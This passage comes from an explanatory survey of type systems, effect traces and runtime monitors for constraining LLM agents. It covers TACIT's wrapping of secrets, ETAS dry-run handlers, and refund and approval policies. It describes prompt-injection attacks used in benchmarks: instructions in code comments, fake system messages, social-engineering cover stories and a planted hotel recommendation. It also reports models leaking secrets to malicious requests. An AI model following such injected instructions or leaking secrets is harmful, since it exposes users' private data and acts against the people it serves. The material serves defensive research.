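`map` applies a function to the contents and wraps the result. The thin arrow requires the function to be pure, so it can transform the contents but has no capability for sending them anywhere. In the paper's general design, a program can open the wrapper only if it holds a separate access capability, which a cleared user may have but the agent does not. Another method combines two wrapped values, so a program can, for example, compare two confidential contracts.

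Suppose that the shop keeps complaints in a private folder and asks the agent to summarise one. The agent could write this:

```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val complaint = readClassified("/shop/private/complaint.txt")
  chat("Summarise this complaint:", complaint)
}
println(summary)
```

The library passes the file-system capability to `readClassified` automatically. The result, `complaint`, has type `Classified[String]`. The function `chat` sends it to the trusted local model, which can read the text and returns a summary in another wrapper. The block's result contains no file-system capability, so it can leave the block, and the compiler accepts the program.

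The trusted local model has no tools, so if the complaint contains an instruction to issue a refund, the model may write a misleading summary but cannot pay anyone. It must also retain nothing from one complaint to the next, or one customer's details could appear in another's summary. The type of `chat` cannot guarantee this separation, and Odersky and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the service.

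`println` writes to two output channels. The user's terminal shows the summary, and the channel back to the agent shows only `Classified(****)`. Ordinary values appear in full on both.

Now suppose that the agent tries to print the complaint from inside `map`:

```
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val complaint = readClassified("/shop/private/complaint.txt")
  complaint.map { text => println(text) }
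}
```

Here `text` is the unwrapped complaint, and printing it would show it to the agent. But `println` needs a capability for input and output. If we call that capability `io`, the compiler compares these two types:

```
found:     String ->{io} Unit
required:  String -> Unit
```

The function is not pure, so the program fails to compile and never reads the file. An agent in the tests tried to print a GitHub key this way, and another program tried to write classified text to a file from inside `map`. Opening a new file-system block there would not work, because `requestFileSystem` needs the `io` capability too.

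The protection also lasts across turns of a conversation. TACIT can keep definitions from one turn to the next, so if the user asks how long the summary is, the agent can write `println(summary.map(_.length))`. The user sees the number, while the agent sees the redacted text. The wrapped summary is still available, but the file-system capability ended when its block did.

The wrapper prevents the agent from doing some useful work. For example, the shop might want the agent to refund any customer whose complaint describes a broken item. To do that inside `map`, the agent would need a function that captures `payments`, and the compiler would reject it. Either an employee would have to read the summary and decide, or the shop would have to let the agent read the complaint and accept the risk. The wrapper also protects only data that somebody has marked as private.

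### Do secrets leak in practice?

Odersky and colleagues tested this on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, some of which required working with the secrets, such as anonymising employee reviews. They combined each task with 10 prompt injections. The simplest were instructions in code comments. More elaborate ones imitated system messages or supplied ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets.

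In another 11 tasks, the user was the attacker. Five asked for secrets directly, and six used a cover story, such as an administrator's emergency credential change. This gave 131 trials per model. The researchers ran each trial twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text, and counted it as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Secure, wrapped | Secure, plain text |
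|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

The plain-text runs were 98.5% secure for Claude and 91.6% for MiniMax. Most of the leaks came from the few malicious requests, where Claude leaked secrets in two and MiniMax in eight. The injections produced three leaks, all from MiniMax. With wrapping, the runs were 100% secure, as expected from the design, so the test mainly checks whether the implementation has gaps that these attacks could exploit. None of the tasks described in the paper requires a model to search systematically for flaws in the compiler or the library.

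The agents still completed most of the ordinary tasks with wrapping. Claude completed 99.2% of them, compared with 83.3% without wrapping, and MiniMax completed 90.0%, compared with 88.3%. Claude's large difference is weak evidence that wrapping helps, because Odersky and colleagues suspect that their time and turn limits account for part of it. Claude also sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injection.

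One objection is that the researchers wrote this benchmark themselves. They argue that existing benchmarks measure whether an attacker can make an agent take a chosen action, whereas they needed to measure whether secrets cross a particular boundary. They based their attacks on the methods of AgentDojo, an established prompt-injection benchmark. They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo's unchanged tasks and attacks, which cover banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel.

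These runs used Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, with 963 injection trials for each. One attack succeeded, in the travel tasks with o4-mini-high. The user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, so its answer mentioned the second hotel. AgentDojo scores attacks by matching text, so it counted this as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues attribute the result to the scoring, because their policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. That is a fair defence of the type system, but the user did receive the attacker's advertisement.

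It is less clear how much of AgentDojo's result comes from purity. The interface for these tasks also wraps most text from outside, which keeps injected instructions away from the agent's main model. The published type of its `sendMoney` operation includes no capability, and the agents' instructions include a warning that side effects inside `map` run immediately. An agent therefore seems able to make a payment from inside `map` in these tests, which TACIT's general library is designed to prevent.

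TACIT's agents completed between 40.0% and 68.6% of the AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model and the domain. Odersky and colleagues describe this as comparable with CaMeL, a defence that tracks data during the run, but the gaps were sometimes large. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. The comparison does not include the same models without a defence, so it does not show how much either defence reduces task completion.

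### Does writing Scala make agents less capable?

The researchers compared TACIT with ordinary tool calling on two other benchmarks. One of them, τ²-bench, simulates customer-service conversations, here for an airline and a retailer. Three models attempted each task ten times. They solved more tasks when writing Scala with TACIT in all six combinations of model and domain, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The largest gain was for gpt-oss-120b on the retail tasks, from 53.3% to 57.0%.

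Odersky and colleagues attribute the gain to the structured results that Scala functions return and to the compiler's error messages. They did not test agents that wrote code without capture checking, so the gain may come from writing code at all. The published types for these tasks also contain no capture sets. The operation for cancelling a flight, for instance, takes a reservation number and returns a reservation. The results are therefore better evidence that models can write typed Scala than that they can work within tight limits on their capabilities.

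SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real software issues from GitHub. MiniMax resolved 41.7% of them through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five issues. Odersky and colleagues suggest that coding agents depend more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through their library. With only one model and such a small gap, the result is weak evidence that TACIT hurts performance and no evidence that it helps.

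The compiler rarely delayed agents in the customer-service tasks. Depending on the model and the domain, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs needed a retry, and those needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many errors were unrelated to safety. For example, agents often wrote strings such as `s"costs $50"`, in which Scala treats the dollar sign as the start of a variable name. Checking a program usually took less than a second, far less than the model took to write it.

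### Is it practical to build?

Capture checking is still an experimental feature of Scala, and models have seen few examples of it in training. Odersky and colleagues reply that their agents coped when given a system prompt and a few examples. It is harder to decide how far to trust the checker. The base type system has machine-checked soundness proofs, but the researchers acknowledge that safe mode still needs a proof that it provides the protection they describe. Even with that proof, the guarantee for an agent's code would depend on the compiler implementing safe mode correctly.

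Other languages would need their own extensions. Haskell can separate pure code from code with effects, but it has no built-in object capabilities. The older capability languages E and Joe-E enforce limits only at runtime, so they cannot require in advance that a function be pure.

Somebody also has to build a typed interface for each set of tools. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the airline and retail interfaces are a few hundred lines each, about as long as the tool descriptions they replace. Odersky and colleagues expect agents to help write these interfaces and people to review them before use. Reviewers need to be careful, because the interface determines which operations need a capability and which data arrives wrapped. According to Glama's *TACIT*, a directory page for the project, users can now start with ATC, a ready-made coding agent built on TACIT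 that denies permissions by default.

Odersky and colleagues argue for treating agents as adversaries, although Claude resisted all 120 injections even when the secrets were in plain text, which might suggest that good training is enough. They point to attacks on deployed systems. One researcher used Anthropic's Files API to extract user data, and the security company Check Point ran commands through malicious configuration files in a code repository. Odersky and colleagues also expect companies to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, where even simple mistakes are likely to cause serious harm.

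The argument from mistakes is the more persuasive of the two because it holds even if no one attacks the agent. In the shop, an agent that prints a customer's complaint while debugging its own code would expose the same private details as one that follows an attacker's instructions, and the compiler rejects both programs for the same reason.

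## How can a type constrain the order of actions?

An effect row cannot distinguish `settle`, which asks before it pays, from `settleLate`, which pays before it asks. A type system can distinguish them if it records sequences of operations instead of sets. In Skalka and Smith's (2004) system, the compiler infers a description of the event histories a program might produce. A model checker, a tool that searches through all the states a system can reach, then tests that description against a rule. *Types and trace effects of higher order programs* (Skalka, Smith and Van Horn, 2008) gives a fuller account and calls these descriptions trace effects.

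### From a program to its traces

A trace expression describes a set of traces:

```
1         no action
refund    one request for a refund
S ; T     a trace of S, then a trace of T
S ⊔ T     a trace of S or a trace of T
T*        any number of traces of T, one after another
```

The typing rules look like those for rows. A finished value has the trace expression 1, and a request has its own name. The main change is in how the rules combine the parts of a program:

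```
sequence   Γ ⊢ e₁ : σ | T₁      Γ, x : σ ⊢ e₂ : τ | T₂
           ───────────────────────────────────────────
           Γ ⊢ let x = e₁ in e₂ : τ | T₁ ; T₂

branch     Γ ⊢ v : Bool     Γ ⊢ e₁ : τ | T₁     Γ ⊢ e₂ : τ | T₂
           ────────────────────────────────────────────────────
           Γ ⊢ if v then e₁ else e₂ : τ | T₁ ⊔ T₂
```

With rows, both rules took a union, which discards order and repetition. Here, the sequence rule preserves order and repetition. A function's type includes the trace expression of its body, so the shop's functions now have different types. `settleTwice` is the faulty version that pays twice after one confirmation.

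```
settle      : Order → Unit ! confirm ; (refund ⊔ 1)
settleLate  : Order → Unit ! refund ; confirm
settleTwice : Order → Unit ! confirm ; ((refund ; refund) ⊔ 1)
```

A compiler can infer these types when it has the code, which it doesn't when a program calls a function on somebody else's server. *Coverage Types for Resource-Based Policies* (2025) makes the provider of such a function responsible for declaring its latent effects, and the checker has to assume that the declaration is accurate.

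The model's choices are harder to constrain. If the resolving step lets the model call any of the shop's four operations any number of times, the step's trace expression is (lookup ⊔ confirm ⊔ refund ⊔ email)*, which contains every possible trace, including a refund with no confirmation. To get a useful type, the programmer has to fix the important part of the order in the workflow. For example, the model could look up orders freely before the workflow asks for a confirmation and then either refunds the order or does nothing, which gives lookup* ; confirm ; (refund ⊔ 1).

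### Policies as state machines

A small state machine can express each of the shop's two refund policies, ask-first (no refund before a confirmation) and one-each (a separate confirmation for every refund). The machine starts in the state `none` and moves to a new state as it reads each operation:

```
ask-first     confirm    refund    lookup, email
  none        asked      error     none
  asked       asked      asked     asked

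one-each      confirm    refund    lookup, email
  none        ready      error     none
  ready       ready      none      ready
```

Under ask-first, the machine only has to remember that a confirmation has happened. Under one-each, a refund uses up the confirmation and returns the machine to `none`. The difference appears when the two machines read the trace `confirm, refund, refund`:

```
ask-first     none → asked → asked → asked     accepted
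one-each      none → ready → none  → error     rejected
```

A machine that enters `error` stays there, because no later action by the agent can undo a forbidden payment. The policy is the set of traces that avoid `error`. This set is prefix-closed, which means that if it contains a trace, it also contains every initial part of that trace.

The checker accepts a program if every prefix of the program's traces is in the policy's set. The prefixes for `settle` are the empty trace, `confirm`, and `confirm, refund`, all of which satisfy both policies. `settleLate` violates both policies at its first operation, and `settleTwice` violates only the one-each policy.

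The checker has to consider prefixes because a program might never finish. A function that pays refunds forever has no complete trace, so a checker that considered only complete traces would have nothing to reject. Checking prefixes is also sufficient for policies like these. *Type-Based Temporal Resource Usage Analysis* likewise notes that, for files, a program's trace only has to match a prefix of a permitted trace if safety is the only concern.

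Skalka and colleagues let programmers put such tests inside the program, for instance just before a payment, to check the trace so far. Their type-safety theorem guarantees that no test can fail while a program accepted by the type checker runs.

### Why recursion makes checking harder

A function that calls itself needs a trace expression that refers to itself. This function asks the customer about every order in a list before it pays any refunds. It ignores the answers to keep the code short.

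```
settleAll = fun orders →
  if empty(orders) then ()
  else
    let yes = confirm("Refund this order?") in
    let u   = settleAll(rest(orders)) in
    let r   = refund(first(orders).id, first(orders).price) in ()
```

If T stands for the function's traces, then:

```
T = 1 ⊔ (confirm ; T ; refund)
```

The smallest set that solves this equation contains the empty trace, `confirm, refund`, `confirm, confirm, refund, refund` and so on, each with as many refunds as confirmations. No machine with a fixed number of states can recognise exactly this set, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of outstanding refunds. Sets that finite machines can recognise are called regular, whereas equations like the one for T define context-free sets. The program keeps the numbers equal because its call stack records how many payments remain.

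A compiler can still decide whether a context-free set satisfies a regular policy. It does not need to list the traces, which may be infinitely many. It only needs to find out which states the machine can move between while reading some trace of T. For the one-each machine, the calculation goes like this:

```
T may be 1, so T can take          none → none   and   ready → ready

confirm ; T ; refund, from ready:  ready → ready → ready → none
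so T can also take                 ready → none

confirm ; T ; refund, from none:   none → ready → none → error
so T can also take                 none → error
```

Each line uses movements that the compiler has already found. The machine has three states, counting `error`, so there are at most nine movements and the search must end. The same method works for the traces of unfinished runs. If no trace leads from `none` to `error`, the program satisfies the policy. Here one does, so the compiler rejects `settleAll`. Under ask-first, the search ends without reaching `error`, so the compiler accepts the function.

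The trace `confirm, confirm, refund, refund` leads to the error, even though each refund had its own confirmation. The one-each machine is stricter than the policy because it records only whether an unused confirmation exists, not how many there are. A machine that counted them would need infinitely many states. The policy would then no longer be regular, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one context-free set contains another.

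Attaching a policy to each resource avoids some of this difficulty. In *Resource Usage Analysis*, Igarashi and Kobayashi wanted a general method for checking that programs use resources such as files and memory correctly. For example, a program should close each file it opens and should not use a region of memory after releasing it. Earlier methods mostly handled particular cases, such as memory or locks. In the language of their *Resource Usage Analyzer*, a program creates each resource with its own specification and labels every access to it.

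The shop could treat each refund case as a resource and give it its own one-each machine. `settleAll` would open a case for each order, and the trace of each case would be `confirm, refund`, which the machine accepts. This would also catch a mistake that a single machine for the whole shop misses. If the customer confirmed a refund for one order and the agent refunded another, the shop-wide trace would still be `confirm, refund`, but the second order's trace would contain a refund with no confirmation.

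### False alarms and how to reduce them

Like a row, a trace expression is an over-approximation, so it may contain traces that no run produces. This function asks and pays only if the item arrived damaged, and it ignores the customer's answer.

```
settleDamaged = fun order →
  let yes = if order.damaged
            then confirm("Refund this order?") else false in
  if order.damaged
  then (let r = refund(order.id, order.price) in ()) else ()
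```

Each `if` contributes a choice, so the body has the trace expression (confirm ⊔ 1) ; (refund ⊔ 1). This expression describes four traces: the empty trace, `confirm`, `refund`, and `confirm, refund`. Only the empty trace and `confirm, refund` can happen, because both conditions test the same value. But the checker rejects the function, even though it obeys both policies, because the four traces include `refund` alone, which breaks both.

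A programmer can fix this by putting both operations in one branch, which gives (confirm ; refund) ⊔ 1. An agent that writes its own code could make the same change after reading the compiler's error message. In larger programs, the two tests may be far apart, and it would be better for the checker to detect that they always have the same result.

One way to do this is to investigate each alarm. *Types and Higher-Order Recursion Schemes for Verification of Higher-Order Programs* describes a tool that replaces a program's data with a few true-or-false facts, then model-checks the simplified program. If it finds a violation, it examines the trace and refines the simplification where necessary. For `settleDamaged`, refining the simplification to track `order.damaged` would remove the impossible trace.

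Another way is to let an effect depend on values. The function's effect could then be `confirm, refund` if the order is damaged and the empty trace if it isn't. *Temporal Verification with Answer-Effect Modification* (Sekiyama and Unno, 2023) presents a dependent system of this kind for programs that can capture their continuations, as handlers do. The system covers general temporal properties, including some about runs that never end.

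Nicola, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Accumulative Effects of Higher Order Programs*, automate the search for such dependencies. In most earlier systems, an expression's effect describes only what that expression does. Theirs also takes into account what happened before it. Their typing judgment has the form

```
Γ ; φ ⊢ e : τ & φ′
```

where φ summarises the history up to the expression e and φ′ summarises the history after it. Each summary is organised by the states of the policy's machine. For every state the machine might be in, the analysis records what it knows about the program's variables.

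After the first `if` in `settleDamaged`, an analysis like this would record two possibilities under the ask-first policy:

```
none     order.damaged is false
asked    order.damaged is true
```

The refund happens only if `order.damaged` is true, which rules out `none`, so the machine must be in `asked` and the refund is allowed. A less precise analysis would merge the two lines after the `if`. It would record that the machine could be in either state and that the order might or might not be damaged, but not which state goes with a damaged order.

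The machines in this system also have an accumulator, a memory cell that can hold a number computed from earlier events. A machine could use it to count unused confirmations, so the shop could state the one-each policy exactly. A machine could also add up the refunds on an order and report an error if the total exceeded the price, a rule that a list of operation names cannot express.

Nicola and colleagues implemented the analysis in a tool called evDrift and tested it on 25 small programs with policies that need an accumulator. No existing tool could check these policies directly, so for comparison the researchers translated each program and its policy into an ordinary program without events, which three other tools could check.

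| Tool | Programs verified, out of 25 | evDrift's speed advantage on programs both verified |
|---|---|---|
| evDrift | 23 | |
| Drift | 11 | 25 times |
| MoCHI | 8 | 16 times |
| RCaml/PCSat | 3 | 3.4 times |

The other tools were at a disadvantage because the translation makes programs larger and hides the structure that evDrift uses. The researchers also assembled the test programs themselves, writing some and adapting others from the literature. The results are good evidence that organising the analysis around the policy's states helps with this kind of problem, but we can learn little from them about large programs. evDrift took 35 seconds to analyse a thermostat model only a few lines long, and Drift had not finished after 900 seconds. Waiting 35 seconds for each short program would slow an agent far more than TACIT's compiler does.

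Another response to false alarms is to look for traces that a program can actually produce. *From Traces to Program Incorrectness* (2025) proposes types that act as witnesses to a program's incorrect behaviour. A developer can trust an alarm from such a system, but the absence of an alarm does not prove that the program has no bad traces.

### Running the state machine beside the agent

When a model chooses its calls one at a time, there is no program text from which to infer a trace expression, but the host can still use the policy's state machine as a monitor. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows what such a monitor can enforce, and calls the state machines security automata. The monitor feeds each step to the automaton before the program takes it, and terminates the program if the automaton has no transition for that step.

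Schneider's first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every action. Reading a file moves it to another state, which has no transition for sending a message. The rule depends on complete mediation, so the automaton has to recognise every way of sending a message.

A monitor of this kind checks only the actions that actually occur, so it avoids false alarms like the one for `settleDamaged` and would let that function run. Like other run-time checks, though, it may intervene when work is already half done.

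Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a program enforces nothing but safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. His argument starts from what the monitor can observe:

- It observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run separately. A rule that private data must not influence an email does not do this, because influence depends on what the program would have written if the data had been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all emails after a private file is read.
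- It cannot see the future, and the program may stop at any point. If a partial run breaks the policy, the monitor has to prevent that partial run, even if later steps would have put things right.
- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Ask-first and one-each are both safety properties. Once a forbidden refund appears in the trace, nothing that follows can repair it.

Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must eventually email a receipt to the customer after every refund. The trace `confirm, refund` breaks this rule if the run ends there but satisfies it if an email follows. The rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, and any unfinished run could still satisfy it. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot make the agent send the email after a refund, and stopping the agent before the refund would block refunds that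 the agent would have followed with receipts.

Schneider discusses a similar case, in which a customer pays for a service. After the payment, an automaton can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller may do nothing. Similarly, the shop's monitor could forbid every operation except `email` after a refund, but an agent that then stopped would obey the monitor and still leave the customer without a receipt.

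A deadline doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the rule allows at most ten further steps without a receipt, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the agent at the tenth step, but the customer still gets no email. If the deadline is in seconds, the monitor cannot enforce the rule even by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing.

A type-checker can do more here because it examines the code that will run later. If a workflow has the trace expression confirm ; ((refund ; email) ⊔ 1), every complete run that pays a refund also sends an email. *Resource Usage Analysis for the Pi-Calculus*, by Kobayashi, Suenaga and Wischik, applies this idea to concurrent programs. Their type system guarantees that a program eventually performs necessary actions, such as closing a file, unless it runs forever. For programs that do run forever, *A HAT Trick* (2024) describes a 2014 system by Koskinen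 and Terauchi that keeps a separate description of a program's infinite traces and can therefore be used to reason about liveness.

### Monitors that can change what the agent does

Stopping the agent is a crude response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can alter the sequence of actions. A truncation automaton can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, and an insertion automaton can add them. An edit automaton can do all three.

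An agent might request `confirm, refund, refund, email` under the one-each policy. A truncation automaton stops it at the second refund, so the customer never receives an emailed receipt for the first. A suppression automaton can drop the second refund and let the email through. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and releases it. If the owner later reduces the limit to one use, stopping the program at the second use would leave the resource unreleased, but dropping that use would let the program continue and release it.

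Edit automata can also enforce some liveness rules. To make sure every refund has an emailed receipt, the monitor could hold back the refund until the agent requests the email and then release both. But the shop's `refund` operation returns a receipt that the agent needs to write the email, so the agent would wait forever. The monitor could instead issue the refund and send a standard email immediately, then drop the agent's email when it arrives. This works if the monitor has the information to write the standard email and the shop considers the two emails equivalent.

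Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if the actions it outputs always obey the policy. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy. Transparency is needed because a monitor that blocked everything would be sound but useless.

Transparency has two versions. In precise enforcement, the monitor passes on each action of a valid run before it processes the next. In effective enforcement, the monitor may output a different but equivalent sequence, for example one with two independent actions swapped. The standard receipt email relies on effective enforcement.

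Precise enforcement is usually the right standard for interactive programs, such as agents that make tool calls one at a time, because they need the result of one action before they can choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a program may request operations in any order, even a monitor that can insert and suppress actions can precisely enforce only safety properties. Once the monitor has changed an invalid beginning, it can no longer pass the run through unchanged, even if later steps would make the run valid.

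The result holds only when the program is completely unconstrained, and static checking can constrain it. Ligatti and colleagues describe a policy that requires a program to close all its resources before it exits. A truncation automaton cannot enforce this policy on its own, because it cannot determine whether a program that opens a resource will later close it. If a tool has already inserted the closing actions at every exit, the automaton can safely let the program open the resource. The shop could do the same by having the workflow, not the model, send a receipt after every refund. A type-checker could verify this part of the workflow, and the monitor would only have to enforce the confirmation rules while the model is choosing actions.

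## What becomes of the limits when an action is intercepted or simulated?

A handler can simulate an action as well as redirect it. Suppose the shop wants to find out which refunds its agent would pay, without paying any. It can use a handler that returns a provisional receipt and does nothing else:

```
preview = handler { refund(id, amount), k → k(pending) }
```

Inside `preview`, `settle` has the row {confirm}, because the standard rule for handlers removes every operation the handler intercepts. `settleLate`, which pays before requesting confirmation, has the same row. Both rows are accurate, since no payment can reach the host, but neither shows that the code requested a refund.

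This does little harm when a programmer wrote the code in advance, because the compiler also checks the live version, where `refund` is back in the row. It matters more when a model chooses the calls during the run. The shop would test such an agent by simulating its refunds and monitoring the trace for broken rules. If the monitor reads only the operations that reach the host, an agent that issues a refund before asking for confirmation leaves only `confirm` in the trace, which satisfies both refund policies. The test then passes, and the fault first appears when the agent issues real refunds.

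### Why people simulate an agent's actions

Command-line programs often offer a dry run, a simulation that prints what the program would do and changes nothing. *In praise of dry run* (Warne, 2026) describes adding one to an application that produces reports and sends notification emails.

Agents don't always manage this. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 report from a user of aider, a programming assistant that runs in a terminal. The user wanted to review a patch, a set of proposed edits, before anything changed. Such a patch would show the agent's full request to write without carrying it out. With `--show-diffs`, aider modified the files, and adding `--dry-run` produced no patch. aider's *Options reference* lists the two options under separate headings, one for output and one for Git.

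*Claude::Agent::DryRun*, a Perl module for agents built on the Claude Agent SDK, comes closer. According to MetaCPAN, it intercepts the tools that modify files and can pass each tool's name and input to the developer's own code, which can save them for review after the run.

*Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) applies handlers more generally. One sample script uses a model to list topics in a research area and then describe each one. The script only names these operations, and the handlers around it determine how they run. One set of handlers sends the requests to a model in parallel, which takes about 5 seconds instead of 20. Another replays recorded replies, so a developer can test the script without a model.

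Wang also tried this on Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model proposes and scores several partial solutions at each step. With parallel handlers, three puzzles that involved making 24 from four numbers took 34 to 37 seconds each, compared with 413 to 465 seconds when the requests ran one at a time. That is 11 to 13 times as fast, although the paper gives the average as 10.88, which is lower than any of the three results. Both versions used the same search script.

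Developers therefore have good reason to swap handlers often, since it is easy and useful. But Wang's scripts are ordinary Python without effect types, so nothing checks which operations a script may request, or whether a test run obeys the rules that apply to a live run.

### Two records of the same program

ETAS keeps two records. The row ε lists the operations that may reach the caller. The summary A is a trace expression for everything the code requests, in order, including requests that a handler intercepts. A judgment contains both:

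```
Γ ⊢ e : τ | ε ▷ A
```

For requests, sequences, branches and calls, the row follows the usual rules for effect rows and the summary follows those for trace expressions. Handlers need a rule of their own:

```
Γ ⊢ e : τ | ε ▷ A
h intercepts H, and its clauses have row ε_h and summary A_h
────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
Γ ⊢ handle e with h : τ | (ε \ H) ∪ ε_h ▷ pref(A ∥ A_h*)
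```

The row follows the standard rule, which subtracts the intercepted operations. The summary subtracts nothing. Its parts have these meanings:

```
A_h*         the clauses may run any number of times
A ∥ A_h*     their requests may fall anywhere among those of e,
             but each side keeps its own order
pref(...)    the run may stop at any point, because a clause
             may abandon e instead of resuming it
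```

The clause in `preview` requests nothing, so its A_h is 1. The shop's two functions now differ:

```
handle settle(order) with preview
    {confirm} ▷ pref(confirm ; (refund ⊔ 1))

handle settleLate(order) with preview
    {confirm} ▷ pref(refund ; confirm)
```

The interleaving makes the summary imprecise when a clause makes requests of its own. The shop's `viaAccountant` handler emails an accountant in response to a refund request, so the email always comes after the request. But `A ∥ email*` allows the email at any point, even before the customer has confirmed. A rule against emailing the accountant before a refund request would hold in every run, but the checker could not prove it from this summary.

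ETAS also requires a clause to resume the program at most once, as its last action. If a clause could resume twice, the rest of the program would run twice, and A would describe only one of those runs. Wang's handlers have the same limit because Python cannot resume a computation twice without changes to its runtime. Methods that backtrack, such as some kinds of search, would benefit from handlers that can resume more than once.

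### Previewing a patch

Tan and colleagues illustrate the design with a code-review workflow. A reviewer agent proposes a patch, and a workflow asks a person to approve it before writing it to the repository. With shortened names, the operations and the second half of the workflow are:

```
read    : Path → Text     read a source file
approve : Patch → Bool    ask a person to approve a patch
write   : Patch → Unit    apply a patch to the repository

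submit = fun p →
  let yes = approve(p) in
  if yes then write(p) else ()

dryRun = handler { write(p), k → k(()) }
```

The reviewer's specification allows only `read` and queries to its own model.

`submit` has the row {approve, write} and the summary approve ; (write ⊔ 1). The main program runs `submit` inside `dryRun`, which removes `write` from the row but not from the summary. A person still has to answer the approval question, because `dryRun` intercepts only the write.

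At run time, ETAS records requests separately from commits, which are actions that the host has carried out. If the person approves the patch, the two versions leave these records:

```
live       approve: requested, committed    write: requested, committed
dry run    approve: requested, committed    write: requested, handled
```

A handler that printed the patch before resuming would have given aider's user what they wanted. The repository would have stayed unchanged, and the print operation would have appeared in both the row and the summary.

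Suppose someone edits the reviewer so that it writes a patch inside `dryRun`. The reviewer's row is still {read}, but its summary now contains `write`, which its specification does not allow. The summary also exposes an edit that moves `write` ahead of `approve` in `submit`, since the summary then becomes `write ; approve`.

### From a specification to a monitor

Programmers write ETAS specifications as short clauses. `+read` allows an operation, `-write` forbids one, and `approve >> write` requires an approval request before any write. The compiler translates the clauses into a trace expression P for the permitted traces. For `approve >> write`, the result is:

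```
P = 1 ⊔ (approve ; (approve ⊔ write)*)
```

This permits the empty trace and any sequence of the two operations that starts with `approve`. It permits no other operations, so a workflow that also reads files needs `+read`.

The compiler then builds a monitor, in which each state stands for the set of continuations that P still permits:

```
           approve    write    anything else
  start    asked      error    error
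  asked    asked      asked    error
```

To check a program, the compiler follows its summary through the monitor and collects the states in which a complete trace can end. No trace can leave `error`, so the final states also reveal any violation along the way. There are three possible outcomes:

| Summary | Final states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| approve ; (write ⊔ 1) | asked | proved |
| write ; approve | error | rejected |
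| (approve ; write) ⊔ (write ; approve) | asked, error | monitor kept for the run |

Because of the last outcome, ETAS accepts more programs than a checker that rejects a program if any of its possible traces breaks the policy. Such a checker would wrongly reject the shop's `settleDamaged`, while ETAS would accept it and keep a monitor that never has to intervene. However, a program with a real fault in one branch also compiles, and only the monitor will catch the fault. A developer therefore needs to know whether the compiler proved that the program follows the policy or left the check to the monitor.

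An ETAS summary has to be regular, so it cannot express that the recursive function `settleAll` makes exactly as many refunds as confirmations. For recursive functions, the formal system instead takes a supplied summary and verifies that the function's body stays within it. With the summary 1 ⊔ (confirm ; confirm* ; refund*), the checker can prove that no refund comes before a confirmation. The looser summary (confirm ⊔ refund)* is also valid, but it would leave a monitor in place.

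### What "approval before write" leaves open

Like the shop's rules about `confirm`, `approve >> write` requires only that the program asks. This version of `submit` ignores the answer:

```
submitAnyway = fun p →
  let yes = approve(p) in write(p)
```

Its summary is approve ; write, so the compiler proves that it satisfies the rule. In the original, the `if` provides the missing protection. But the type-checker only requires the condition to be a Boolean, so it would also accept a condition that tested something other than the person's answer.

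One request also covers any number of later actions, as under the shop's ask-first policy. No combination of ETAS's clauses can prevent this, because they can require that one operation has come before another, but not that it has come again since the last write. Any specification that permits `approve, write` therefore also permits `approve, write, write`. The underlying calculus is more expressive and accepts any regular, prefix-closed set of traces. In its notation, `pref((approve ; approve* ; write)*)` requires a new approval request for each write.

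The monitor for `submit` restarts each time a program calls the function, so two calls need two approval requests. A later edit would be dangerous if it made several writes within one call. The monitor also does not check arguments, so a person could approve one patch and the workflow could write another.

The host's grant check covers part of this, and it can depend on the actual arguments and the history of the run. Tan and colleagues propose using it to check permissions for the target path and consent for the particular patch. A grant rule that required an unused approval of the same patch would prevent both repeated writes and substituted patches.

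However, somebody has to write that rule correctly, and the formal history lacks some of the information the rule needs. Each event includes an operation's arguments but not its result, so an approval and a refusal leave the same record. The host itself has to keep track of the person's answer.

The host also doesn't apply the grant check to a write that a handler intercepts, so a dry run of a patch to a protected file can succeed even though the host would refuse the patch in the live run. The dry run would then not meet Warne's expectation that it accurately show what the real command will do.

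A developer might try to enforce approval in the handler for the write:

```
askFirst = handler {
  write(p), k →
    let yes = approve(p) in
    if yes then (let u = write(p) in k(u)) else ()
}
```

A person has approved every write that escapes this handler. But if `approve >> write` applies to the handler and the code inside it together, the program stops at the first write, because ETAS checks a request against the monitor before it looks for a handler, and nobody has requested approval yet. The formal checker does not reject the program in advance, because interleaving produces some traces in which `approve` comes first. Instead, it keeps a monitor, which stops every run that tries to write.

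The developer can avoid this by giving the intention and the action different names. The agent requests `propose`, and the handler for `propose` requests `approve` and then, if the answer is yes, requests `write`. With the specification `+propose & approve >> write`, the checker can prove the order because every write in the handler's summary follows an approval request.

### What the theorems guarantee

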